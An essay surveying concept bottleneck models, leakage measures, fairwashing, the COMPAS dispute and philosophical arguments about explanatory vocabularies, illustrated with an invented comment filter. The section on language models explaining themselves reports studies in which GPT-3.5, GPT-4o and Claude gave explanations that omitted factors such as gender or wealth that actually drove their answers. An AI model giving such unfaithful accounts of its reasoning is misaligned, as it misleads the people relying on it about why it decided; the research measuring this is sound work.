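Most measures of leakage apply to bottleneck models that learn to score concepts from examples with reference scores. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare how much the two sets of scores reveal about the label. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

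Here cᵢ is the reference score, ĉᵢ the learned score and y the label. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before any score is known, and the mutual information I is the amount by which knowing a score reduces that uncertainty. A CTL of 0 means that the learned score contains no more information about the label than the reference score does. A model's CTL is the average over its concepts. A companion measure makes the same comparison for information about other concepts.

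Suppose the website runs its filter as a bottleneck. Half of the comments insult somebody and are removed, and 60% of the insulting comments and 20% of the others use profanity. A correct 0/1 score for profanity reduces the uncertainty about whether a comment is removed by about 12%. The model has learned to score profanity as 0.9 for comments with both profanity and an insult, 0.6 for profanity alone, 0.4 for an insult alone and 0.1 for neither. Every score is correct when rounded to 0 or 1, but the unrounded scores show exactly which comments contain an insult. They therefore eliminate all the uncertainty, and the CTL is 0.88. A rule that removes every comment with a profanity score of at least 0.4 gets 90% of the decisions right, compared with 70% using the rounded scores.

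Parisini and colleagues tested CTL by replacing learned concept scores with the correct ones, which should not hurt performance if the model uses the concepts as named. On one set of synthetic images, two models identified nearly every concept and label correctly. Given the correct scores, one model matched a classifier trained on those scores, and the other scored 67 percentage points below that classifier. CTL was higher for the second model. Across eight experiments, which used images and tables but no text, the correlation between CTL and this gap ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

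Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, supply figures for text. They illustrate leakage with the concept "athletic performance" in a model that sorts news articles. Early in training, its scores differed clearly between articles about technology, music and food, although athletic performance has no obvious reason to be more present in one of these than another. The table gives their results for AG News and for DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries sorted by type:

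| Method | AG News accuracy | AG News CTL | DBpedia accuracy | DBpedia CTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free, based partly on CB-LLM | 91.0% | 0.212 | 99.2% | 0.383 |
| CT-CBM | 91.0% | 0.244 | 99.3% | 0.448 |
| Concepts and labels trained separately | 86.6% | 0.028 | 97.3% | 0.027 |
| Moreau and colleagues' method | 90.6% | 0.005 | 99.2% | 0.003 |

Their own method penalises an estimate of CTL during training, which partly explains its low scores. A separate test on news articles with pictures supports the method, which was the only one whose accuracy kept improving as the researchers corrected its concept scores. CT-CBM's accuracy fell. Training the concept scores without using the label also removed most of the leakage on both text collections, but lowered accuracy on AG News by about four points.

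Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measure leakage from the other end, by testing whether concepts that should be useless for the task turn out to be useful. They rank the k concepts by how strongly their reference scores correlate with the label, weakest first. They then train a simple classifier on the first concept, on the first two, and so on, once with the learned scores and once with the reference scores. The measure, called LEAK, averages the advantage of the learned scores:

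LEAK = (1 / kZ) × Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0)

The sum runs over ℓ from 1 to k. Each gap_ℓ is the difference in F1, a measure of classification quality, between the two classifiers trained on the first ℓ concepts. Z is 1 minus the average F1 with the reference scores, which makes 1 the highest possible value. In their illustration, a model that recognises men in photographs of celebrities encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". They used LEAK and several other measures on image models that learn concepts from vision-language models, and found that accuracy is a poor indicator of concept quality.

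Both CTL and LEAK depend on the reference scores. If "how unacceptable the comment is" is on the list, its reference score already determines the label, so a learned score can't reveal anything more about the label and the CTL is 0. Circular annotation also goes undetected if it has already affected the reference scores. For the text collections in the table, the reference labels came from Bhan and colleagues' work, in which a language model names the concepts in each text. The low values show that the trained models added little leakage to those labels, but not how much the labels already contained.

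### Filters, prompts and rounded scores

One common defence is to remove concepts that resemble the label. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) uses this defence in an image pipeline that follows earlier work by Oikarinen and colleagues. A language model lists features for each class, and the pipeline drops those longer than 30 tokens. It then drops every concept whose embedding has a similarity above 0.85 to a class name, where 1 means the same direction. Finally, it removes one of any two concepts whose similarity to each other is above 0.9.

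The filter works best when the label names a thing. It would catch "a goldfish" as a concept for the class "goldfish". The comment filter's label, "removed", shares neither words nor subject with the proxy "how unacceptable the comment is", so that proxy might well pass. "Customer Recommendation" could likewise pass as a concept for "four stars". A similarity threshold can also delete useful concepts. Uyterlinde and colleagues note that "white undertail covert" and "white undertail feather" may have very similar embeddings, even though the difference could matter for telling birds apart.

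Another option is to forbid the label in the prompt that asks for concepts, but a language model can still write "breaks the community guidelines" instead of "should be removed". Applying the ban to the scoring prompt is more promising, because a model that isn't told the task should be less likely to guess the label. Ludan and colleagues come close to this. They ask GPT-4 about each concept separately, with its own description and scoring guide, and have it quote the passage that supports its answer, which lets a person check the score. Separate questions cost more, because the number of calls to GPT-4 grows with the length of the list, and they don't help when a concept is itself a proxy for the label.

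Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, check a concept vocabulary before training. They found that some image bottlenecks remain over 85% accurate when random strings or terms from Roman law replace the concepts, for the same algebraic reason as in the formula about autumn and bicycles. Their check measures whether the scores for each image or class concentrate on a few concepts, as they should if the concepts are relevant. It may flag a list of Roman law terms, but a list of the class names would probably do very well on it.

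Rounding scores to 0 or 1 removes any information carried by the decimals. In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, models that learned the concepts separately and rounded the scores had a CTL near zero throughout. But the rounded scores can still reveal the label when taken together. In CB-LLM's training data, for instance, a negative film review gets 0 on every concept that ChatGPT listed for positive reviews, so a model can infer the label from the pattern of zeros, even if each concept is sensible.

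### Where the accuracy of bottleneck models comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found a similar pattern in the most widely used test of bottleneck models, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. One person annotated each photograph with visible features, such as the colour of the wings. Later researchers replaced these annotations with a majority vote for each species, so all photographs of a species have the same scores on 112 concepts. A model that recognises the species can therefore predict every score correctly without detecting the features themselves. The voted scores match the original annotations for only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs.

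Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the original annotations alone, and the best identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time. Reported accuracies for bottleneck models that learn from the same photographs exceed 70%. The extra accuracy may be legitimate, since the annotations are noisy and a photograph shows more than a yes-or-no answer records. To find out where it comes from, the researchers varied the models' design and measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the concept scores.

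With concept scores computed from the whole image, the classifier was right 72% of the time, and rounding the scores made no difference. When each score came from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, the classifier's accuracy fell to 43%, close to what the annotations support. The models' concept accuracy also fell, from 96% to 90%, so the smaller view removed some legitimate information. Training these restricted models on species and concepts together raised the classifier's accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 71%. Saralajew and colleagues warn that swapping one network for another may change more than the size of the patch, so the figures don't show exactly how much each cause contributes to the accuracy.

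Patches alone did not make the models base each concept on the right evidence. With the voted scores, the models often recognised features of the body, wings and tail from the head, which is the best clue to the species. In another popular type of bottleneck, blurring the relevant part of the bird lowered the concept's score by an average of 0.034 on a 0-to-1 scale, barely more than blurring a random area did. However, blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases.

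An auditor can run the equivalent test on text by deleting the swear words from a few hundred comments and scoring them again. If the "uses profanity" score hardly changes, it depends on something else in the comment.

### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should stop treating all leakage as a defect. Real vocabularies are nearly always incomplete, so a model restricted to its named concepts will make avoidable mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies information the concepts lack and each concept's own information stays in a separate part of the representation, where a person can correct it. Critics say leakage makes models uninterpretable, but he replies that this claim can't be tested until they define interpretability.

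His main example is a model of the bird photographs with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed numbers. An extra training term rewards it for predicting correctly when given the correct concept scores. This leaky model identified 73.3% of species, compared with 47.6% for a model that used only the named concepts. Both detected the concepts about equally well, and correcting the concepts helped the leaky model more. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species, about as many as two non-leaky models share when trained from different random starting points. Without the extra training term, the overlap was 2.0.

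This is good evidence that leakage need not ruin a model's use of its named concepts, and accuracy matters to anyone who runs a model. A website would want its filter to catch published home addresses even if nobody had put privacy on the list of concepts. But comparing only the five largest weights misses most of the leakage's effect. The 500 unnamed numbers rarely appear among those five, yet they presumably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy. The top five weights therefore give nearly the same explanation for both models, although one relies much more on unnamed information.

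The example also avoids the worst kind of leakage, because its extra information is in unlabelled numbers and a weight on a named concept can still mean what it appears to mean. If the information about insults were hidden in the score for "uses profanity", as in the bottleneck with a CTL of 0.88, the weight would have the wrong name. Espinosa Zarlenga's condition about separate parts excludes this in principle, but he concedes that it is hard to enforce directly and relies on the training term to encourage it. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage may be benign, but ask researchers to find its source before crediting the accuracy to the concepts.

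His defence applies to models that make decisions, and an auditor's surrogate doesn't make any. Leakage can raise the surrogate's fidelity, but that doesn't help a reader if the gain comes from information the concept names don't describe. For the filter that also penalises advertising, insults and profanity alone explain 83% of the variance in scores. Adding "how unacceptable the comment is" could raise that to 97%. Without it, the weights stay at 2 and 1, and the unexplained 17% gives the auditor a reason to read the comments the formula gets wrong, where the advertisements are.

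## How the list frames the model for its readers

A list with no missing confounders or label proxies can still give readers the wrong idea of a filter. Framing is the effect of the selection, detail and wording of the concepts on what a reader concludes about the model. It can occur even when every weight is correct. The examples that follow all use the original comment filter, which gives 2 points for an insult and 1 for profanity, and removes a comment at 2 points. Only the published list changes.

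### Four ways to describe one filter

The choice of concepts to list can change whom the filter appears to target. Suppose half of the site's comments are about football, and 60% of those contain profanity, compared with 10% of the rest. Half of all comments insult somebody, regardless of subject or profanity. An auditor who lists "insults a person" and "is about football", but not profanity, reports weights of 2 and 0.5, since omitted-variable bias moves part of profanity's weight to football. The formula explains 87% of the variance in the scores. Football comments do score half a point more on average, but a reader of this list could easily conclude that the site looks down on football fans.

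Listing a concept that has no effect on the model's output can still change how readers see the model. If the website adds "criticises the website" with a weight of 0, the formula gives the same results, but readers learn that the filter doesn't penalise criticism of the website. Without that entry, they may suspect that it does.

The level of detail affects which concept looks most important. Many explanations rank concepts by how much they contribute on average, which is the weight times the share of comments that have the concept. The table shows what happens if the auditor splits insults into five equally common kinds, such as insults to intelligence, appearance or family, and no comment contains more than one kind:

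| Concept | Weight | Share of comments | Average points per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults a person | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Each of the five kinds of insult | 2 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Uses profanity | 1 | 35% | 0.35 |

Insults come first when the list has a single concept for them, but profanity comes first when they are split into five kinds, even though the five together still contribute 1 point. If the list has a length limit, such as the 32 concepts that most of Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants preferred, splitting insults also leaves less room for other concepts.

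The name of a concept can change a reader's opinion even if the scores stay the same. The auditor who listed only "is written in anger" found a weight of 1.4. If the auditor relabels the same scores "is written with passion", the weight is still 1.4, but the filter now seems to silence people who care instead of keeping discussion civil. Auditors have to choose a name whenever a program finds a feature before anyone has named it, as in Wedgwood and colleagues' study of language-model judges. One check is to have a second scorer apply the new name to fresh comments. "I adore this band" is passionate but not angry, so the new scores would differ from the old ones. The check can't distinguish pairs such as "blunt" and "rude" if people apply both words to the same comments and differ only in whether they approve.

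Finally, the auditor chooses whether the presence or absence of a feature counts as 1. Replacing "insults a person" with "contains no insult" changes the starting point but not the final scores. With the original concept, a comment starts at 0 and gains points for bad behaviour. With the reversed one, it starts at 2, which is enough for removal, and stays up only if it loses points for being polite.

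Splitting, renaming or reversing a concept in these ways changes no prediction, so the edited-text test cannot show that one version is better than another. The football list leads to different predictions, and testing a polite comment about a match would reveal its flaw.

### A vocabulary made of adjectives

A real vocabulary can have a slant that nobody intended. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) presents a bottleneck model that recognises hate speech and counter speech (replies that oppose hate), using only adjectives as concepts. The researchers took an initial set from the academic literature, then extended and refined it with the help of social scientists. To score a comment on an adjective, the program asks a language model whether the adjective describes the comment, and uses the probability that the answer begins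 with "yes" as the score.

The researchers scored 100 offensive German posts and listed the ten adjectives with the highest average scores. In their English translation, these are pejorative, relativizing, defamatory, "eticizing" (the German word means labelling), derogatory, devaluing, degrading, prejudiced, slanderous and, again, defamatory. Most are words a critic of the posts would choose, and their writers would accept few of them. "Slanderous" also implies that a claim is false, which a language model often can't establish from the post alone. A sample of offensive posts should produce negative words, however, and the full list also has adjectives for counter speech.

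Several of the adjectives mean roughly "belittling", so one property takes up several places in the top ten. The translation also repeats "defamatory", using it for two different German words. None of the ten names a post's subject. If somebody used this vocabulary to explain the invented filter that reacts to any mention of an identity group, "prejudiced" might receive much of the weight, and the explanation would then wrongly attribute the filter's behavior to prejudice among the commenters.

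One version of the model also penalises adjectives that are relevant to more than one class, so that each explanation relies on fewer words. This lowers performance by only about 1%. But a word like "emotional", which could describe both an attack and the reply to it, would lose influence. The explanations could therefore make hate speech and counter speech look more different than they are.

None of this shows up in the performance figures. The adjective model averaged an F1 of 0.685 across five datasets, compared with 0.713 for the best large network the researchers trained, and it beat that network on two of the five. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also have a reasonable case for adjectives, which capture tone and intent and are easy for people to check. An auditor could reduce the slant by adding concepts that describe what a post is about and whom it addresses.

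### Leaving out what readers object to

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, measured how much the choice of features changes people's trust in a model. They recruited 47 law students with some knowledge of bail decisions and used records of about 32,000 defendants in the United States, with 37 features each. The students first marked which features a model of bail risk should use or leave out. They most often chose to leave out race and gender, and to use earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.

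The researchers then built a model that does the opposite. It uses race and gender and ignores the two features the students wanted. It consists of if-then rules, so people could read the model itself as well as explanations of it. The researchers also generated three explanations, again as if-then rules. Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main test. Each saw either the model or one explanation, chosen at random, and answered whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it:

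| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row has only about ten students, so one or two people could account for the difference between 70% and 88%. The difference between the first two rows and the last two is much too large for that, and the students' written reasons also centred on race and gender. The instructions warned that the explanations were correlational, not causal, but most students who saw neither race nor gender in them still trusted the model.

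A summary can match 98% of a model's decisions without mentioning race even if the model relies on race, because other features can stand in for it. Most people shown such a summary would infer, as the students did, that race plays little part. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that such a summary can even have perfect fidelity, using a model with one prohibited and one welcome feature that always have the same value. The same problem arises with the 5,000 comments in which every insult contains the word "you".

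The remaining six students could query the explanations, for example by asking how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that a selective list misleads readers less when they can ask for another one.

People do not always follow an AI that gives a plausible explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked participants to judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers, with help from an AI system. Some received "bogus explanations", which were plausible but did not reflect how the system reached its prediction. Participants tended to trust their own intuition, and fewer of those with bogus explanations followed the AI. People may be more confident about songs than about bail risk, and following one suggestion is different from approving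 a model for use in court.

### Explanations from a party with an interest

Lakkaraju and Bastani misled their participants on purpose, and a company may have a reason to do the same. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use that term for promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They imagine a company that faces complaints from a group of people and has to explain its decisions to them. Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of rules that minimise

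(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness here is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. A higher β steers the program toward fairer-looking explanations over more faithful ones, and λ keeps the list short. The program produces many candidates, and the company can choose among them.

In the first test, a model predicted whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and its rates for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. The researchers considered only explanations with less than half of that difference and chose the one with the highest fidelity, which had a difference of 5.8 points and a fidelity of 90.8%. An auditing tool that ranks features by influence put gender second in the original model and last in the explanation. The second test, on reoffending, was less convincing because the best explanation contradicted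 the model on about a quarter of the decisions, though it reduced the difference between racial groups from 17 points to 8.

Fairwashing also works for individual complaints, where an explanation has to match the model on only one person's decision. For each of 2,634 women whom the income model rejected, LaundryML found a rule list that also rejected her and had no measurable unfairness among people similar to her.

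Two years later, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the test on four datasets with several kinds of model. Explanations with less than half the model's unfairness still had fidelities above 92% on income, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit default. They worked almost as well on people outside the complaining group. Some also transferred to other models, so a company could update its model and keep the old explanation. The credit result is weaker because those models had differences of only one to four points. The reoffending models had the largest differences, and their fairer explanations lost the most fidelity.

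Both studies used tables of personal data, not text, and neither tested readers. They show that a company can find such explanations, and the bail experiment shows that similar ones can persuade people.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Sebastian Bordt and three co-authors argue that people usually ask for an explanation when they want to contest a decision, so the giver and the receiver have opposing interests. The giver chooses the method and its settings, and many explanations fit the same model. Because there is no agreed correct explanation, the receiver has little basis for calling the chosen one false. Bordt and his co-authors conclude that explanations produced after the fact cannot deliver the transparency that laws demand, and that other mechanisms would often serve those laws better.

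For the comment filter, this argument applies most strongly to a commenter who receives one explanation from the website and cannot test it. An independent auditor who can submit comments can use the edited-text test to expose a wrong formula, but the test can't be used to choose between "angry" and "passionate" where both fit.

### Race and the COMPAS scores

A list of concepts can frame a model for readers even when the people who chose it acted in good faith. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica studied the scores that COMPAS, a proprietary measure of reoffending risk, gave to defendants in Broward County, Florida. Its journalists had no access to the formula and fitted a logistic regression to the scores, using variables including race, sex, age, criminal history and later arrests. With the other variables fixed, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive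 a higher score. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker replied in 2020, in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. They found that the scores followed a curve when plotted against age, although the company's description of COMPAS implied a straight line. After subtracting an estimate of this curve, they found that the scores do not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. They argue that ProPublica made assumptions about age that do not match the data.

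ProPublica's regression put age into three bands, one of them from 25 to 45. An example with invented numbers shows how such bands can make race appear to affect a score when it doesn't. Suppose the score depends only on age, and is 6 for a 28-year-old and 3 for a 42-year-old. If 60% of the Black defendants in the band are 28 and 40% are 42, their average score is 4.8. If 40% of the white defendants are 28 and 60% are 42, their average is 4.2. A formula that includes only the band and race attributes the difference of 0.6 to race. The auditor has listed age, but too coarsely, so the effect of age within the band acts like a missing confounder.

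The reply does not refute much of the original complaint. A score that penalises youth and past arrests can still put Black defendants at a disadvantage, and "does not necessarily depend" is weaker than "does not depend". ProPublica also reported, separately from its regression, that Black defendants who did not reoffend had received high scores more often than white defendants who did not. The disagreement is about whether race itself explains the scores, and the answer changed with how the analysis handled age. Rudin and her co-authors blame the secrecy of the formula, since nobody would need to guess its shape if it were public.

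### When a language model explains itself

A language model that explains its own answer also chooses the concepts, and it can choose different ones each time. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compared such explanations with the measured effects of concepts. They had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write versions of the question with one concept removed or given another value. They collected 50 answers to each version from the model under study. A concept's effect is the average change in the distribution of answers when the concept changes, and its stated influence is how often the model's explanations cite it as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, so a score of 1 means the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects.

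GPT-3.5 compared a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the genders and left the rest of the text unchanged, it preferred the other candidate, now a woman, in 70%. In its explanations, GPT-3.5 cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

The main experiments used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams:

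| Model | Faithfulness, social bias | Faithfulness, medical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale, and the model is asked who is generally incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that this couldn't be determined. The two GPT models gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. But when Matton and colleagues removed the men's wealth from the question, both often chose the man who had asked for help. For GPT-4o, wealth had an effect of 0.64 but was never mentioned in the explanations, while the men's tasks had an effect of 0.03 and were always mentioned. The researchers attribute the caution to safety training that makes models avoid judgements about social groups. That seems likely, but their test doesn't show why wealth matters.

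One medical question described a young woman who had collapsed and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any concept, at 0.32, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, so a doctor reading the explanations would check the wrong part of the record.

With only 30 questions per task, the 90% interval for GPT-3.5's score on the bias questions runs from 0.42 to 1.00, so the ranking of the models may not hold. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The comparison also depends on which concepts GPT-4o listed, because the researchers could not measure the effect of a concept it left out. A single score can also mislead, since GPT-3.5 scored highest on the bias questions but its explanations concealed social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. Matton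 and colleagues point out that this may be the more harmful fault.

### Whether reporting fidelity is enough

Showing readers an explanation's fidelity can reduce the harm done by its framing, but not eliminate it. LaundryML's explanation for reoffending has a fidelity of 74.8%, and a reader who knew that would have reason to distrust it. The football list would also seem somewhat less credible beside one that explains 100% of the variance.

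High fidelity also limits how large a difference between groups an explanation can hide, but the limit is weak for small groups. Suppose a different filter handles 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are in a regional dialect. It removes 300 of the dialect comments, or 30%, and 900 of the other 9,000, or 10%. A surrogate that leaves up 200 of those 300 dialect comments but otherwise matches the filter has a fidelity of 98%, and appears to remove 10% of both groups. In general, a surrogate with fidelity F can hide a difference of up to

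(1 − F) / p

where p is the smaller group's share of the comments. For two groups of equal size, a fidelity of 98% hides at most 4 percentage points. For a group that makes up 10% of the comments, it can hide 20. Reporting fidelity separately for each group would expose the trick here, since the surrogate matches only 80% of the decisions on dialect comments. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest another check, which is to calculate the range of unfairness among all explanations above a given fidelity. A wide range warns readers that whoever published the explanation had room to choose.

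Neither check would have helped the law students. The misleading explanations in that experiment had fidelities above 97%, and they were designed to conceal which features the model used, not how its decisions differed between groups. Fidelity is even less useful for detecting a change in a concept's name or pole, because such a change leaves it exactly the same.

There is little evidence on how much this matters for text. The bail experiment had real readers, but its features were facts such as race and past arrests, whose names leave less room for interpretation than "angry" or "prejudiced". Matton and colleagues studied text but did not test readers. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues ran a user evaluation, but it was meant to assess how interpretable individual explanations were, not how other words would have changed people's view of the model. None of these studies kept a text model and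 its concept scores fixed, changed only the names, detail or poles of the concepts, and measured what readers concluded.

Such an experiment would need to ask readers both what they expect the filter to do and whether they approve of it, because framing could affect either. Readers of the "angry" list and the "passionate" list might predict the same removals for twenty new comments and disagree only about whether the filter is fair. Better information about the filter's behaviour would then not resolve their disagreement. If they also predicted different removals, examples of actual decisions beside the list could at least correct their predictions.

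## The argument that every explanation is relative to its vocabulary

If renaming a concept can change a reader's opinion of the filter without changing a single prediction, it is tempting to conclude that the filter has no reasons of its own, only reasons under one description or another. The argument for this conclusion runs as follows:

1. Every explanation of a model uses some vocabulary.
2. More than one vocabulary fits the model's behaviour.
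3. Nothing in that behaviour picks out one of the vocabularies.
4. So there is no vocabulary-free fact about why the model made a decision.

People who accept that every explanation is relative to its vocabulary can mean two things. The weak thesis is that a model has many true explanations, and which one to give depends on the question. This is close to common sense. The strong thesis is that no explanation is truer than another, which would make auditing pointless because no audit could be wrong.

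### Explanations as answers to questions

An auditor who explains the filter only by showing people examples of what it does still leaves them to choose a vocabulary. The filter removes "You are an idiot" and leaves up "You are a dentist", but this pair explains the removal only once a reader decides which difference matters. The word "idiot" is an insult, but it also has five letters and begins with a vowel. A complete record of a neural network's calculations would be exact, but its vocabulary would be layers and multiplications, and it would answer hardly anybody's question.

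In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Such a question is incomplete until we know the alternatives. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam and not someone else ate it, why he ate the apple and not a pear, or why he ate it instead of throwing it away. For van Fraassen, a why-question has three parts: the fact to explain, a set of alternatives called the contrast class, and a relevance relation, which determines what kind of factor counts as an answer.

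Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981) illustrates the same idea with the bank robber Willie Sutton. When asked why he robbed banks, Sutton supposedly replied that this was where the money was. The Evolving Thoughts blog post *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena* calls the story apocryphal. The questioner wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of corner shops.

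The filter gives "Shut up, you damn fool" 3 points. The insult explains why the comment was removed instead of staying up, and the profanity explains why it got 3 points instead of 2. Both explanations are true, and they use the same vocabulary.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, turn this into a method for image classifiers. Their program looks for minimal sets of concepts that preserve the classifier's answer when it erases all the others from the network's internal representation, and for minimal sets whose erasure changes the answer. For some pictures of ships, keeping only "harbour" preserved the answer, while erasing "bay" and "countryside" together changed it. A stricter comment filter that removes anything with 1 point or more shows why the two kinds of set can differ. In "Shut up, you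 damn fool", either the insult or the profanity is enough for removal, so the comment would stay up only if both were deleted.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that if nothing limits the relevance relation in van Fraassen's account, anything can explain anything. In one of their examples, the influence of the stars explains the date of President Kennedy's death. If van Fraassen does limit the relation, they argue, he must accept that theories can have an objective merit beyond fitting the observations, which he would not want to do. According to Cani's *The Pragmatics of explanation* (2016), context in van Fraassen's theory affects both which question arises and how people evaluate the answers. This role for context seems to allow the strong thesis.

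The objection is weaker when the question is what made a filter remove a comment, because the answers can be tested. If somebody claims that the site removed "You are an idiot" because it was posted on a Tuesday, an auditor can post it again on Wednesday and see whether it is still removed. People can choose the question, but the filter's behaviour limits the answers.

### A translation that works in both directions

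The claim that several vocabularies fit the same behaviour also needs qualifying, because the edited-text test can eliminate rival explanations that make wrong predictions. The remaining explanations agree about every comment, so having several of them is not much of a threat to truth. But some use very strange concepts, and it is harder to say what is wrong with those.

Nelson Goodman gave the classic example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined "grue" as applying to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and also grue. The same evidence therefore seems to support two predictions, that emeralds examined after the date will be green and that they will be blue. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but Goodman argued that this depends on which words one starts with. Somebody who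 grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

The comment filter has a similar translation. Call a comment consistent if it both insults a person and uses profanity, or does neither. An auditor could replace "uses profanity" with "is consistent" and lose no information, because the insult and consistency scores together determine the profanity score:

profanity = 1 − insult − consistent + 2 × insult × consistent

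Substituting this into 2 × insult + 1 × profanity gives

score = 1 + insult − consistent + 2 × insult × consistent

| Comment | Insults a person | Uses profanity | Is consistent | Score in the new formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 2 |
| "The damn bus was late again." | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |
| "Shut up, you damn fool." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 3 |
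| "The bus was late again." | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 + 0 = 0 |

The new formula is exact but ugly, since it multiplies two concepts together. It would be a mistake to conclude that consistency is a complicated concept and profanity a simple one. A different filter might score comments as 2 × insult + 1 × consistent. In the original concepts, its formula would be

score = 1 + insult − profanity + 2 × insult × profanity

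which is just as ugly. The two vocabularies are mirror images, as "green" and "grue" are.

However, the website's filter is a plain sum in one vocabulary and needs a product in the other, and this is a fact about the filter. So an auditor who prefers simple formulas has a reason to choose "uses profanity" here. In Goodman's example, by contrast, the two hypotheses are equally simple, because "all emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green". A preference for plain sums doesn't settle every case, though, because the list that turned profanity's weight negative also gives a plain sum.

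### Reasons to prefer one vocabulary

Goodman's solution was to prefer predicates that people have often used successfully in predictions, which he called entrenched. Moderators have applied "insults a person" for years, while nobody has applied "is consistent". Entrenchment therefore explains why we prefer "insults a person", but a relativist can accept this, since entrenchment is a fact about people's habits.

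David Lewis proposed a stronger reason in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He argued that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that things that share them really resemble each other. Green things resemble each other in colour, but a green emerald and a blue sapphire can both be grue without such a resemblance. Similarly, comments that use profanity have something in common, whereas "Shut up, you damn fool" and "The bus was late again" are both consistent but otherwise have little in common.

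Naturalness is hard to measure for concepts like these. Lewis took the perfectly natural properties to be something like those of fundamental physics, and the concepts in a comment filter are all far from physics. He allowed for degrees of naturalness, so "insults a person" can still be more natural than "is consistent". But the idea gives little help with closer choices, such as whether to use "rude" or "blunt", or whether to have one concept for insults or five.

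Another approach is to change the text and see what happens. Peter Spirtes showed that the same causal system can have two equivalent descriptions, in sets of variables that translate into each other. Frederick Eberhardt extended the result to linear models in general in *Green and Grue Causal Variables* (2016), and examined how far interventions or a preference for simpler systems could help to choose between the sets. In *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2016), James Woodward suggested several criteria for choosing variables, including that each variable should be able to take any value regardless of the values of the others, and that changing a variable should have an unambiguous effect.

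Three vocabularies for the filter do differently on tests of this sort:

| Vocabulary | Formula is a plain sum | Every combination of scores is possible | Each kind of deletion changes only one concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults a person, uses profanity | yes | yes | yes |
| Number of rule-breaking features, uses profanity | yes | no | no |
| Insults a person, is consistent | no | yes | no |

In the middle row, any comment that contains profanity also has a rule-breaking feature. The last column is about an editor who deletes either an insult or a swear word and nothing else. Deleting "damn" changes both concepts in the middle row, and deleting an insult changes both in the bottom row.

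A relativist can object that the last test is biased. Someone who thinks in terms of insults and consistency would count deleting the insult from "You are an idiot" as two changes, because the comment also becomes consistent. They would count deleting the insult and adding a swear word as a single change. Goodman makes the same move with the date, but here something other than habit counts against it. A comment is a string of words, and deleting one word changes the string less than deleting one and adding another, whatever concepts anybody uses. This reply doesn't extend to every concept, since there may be no particular word whose deletion would make a comment less sarcastic.

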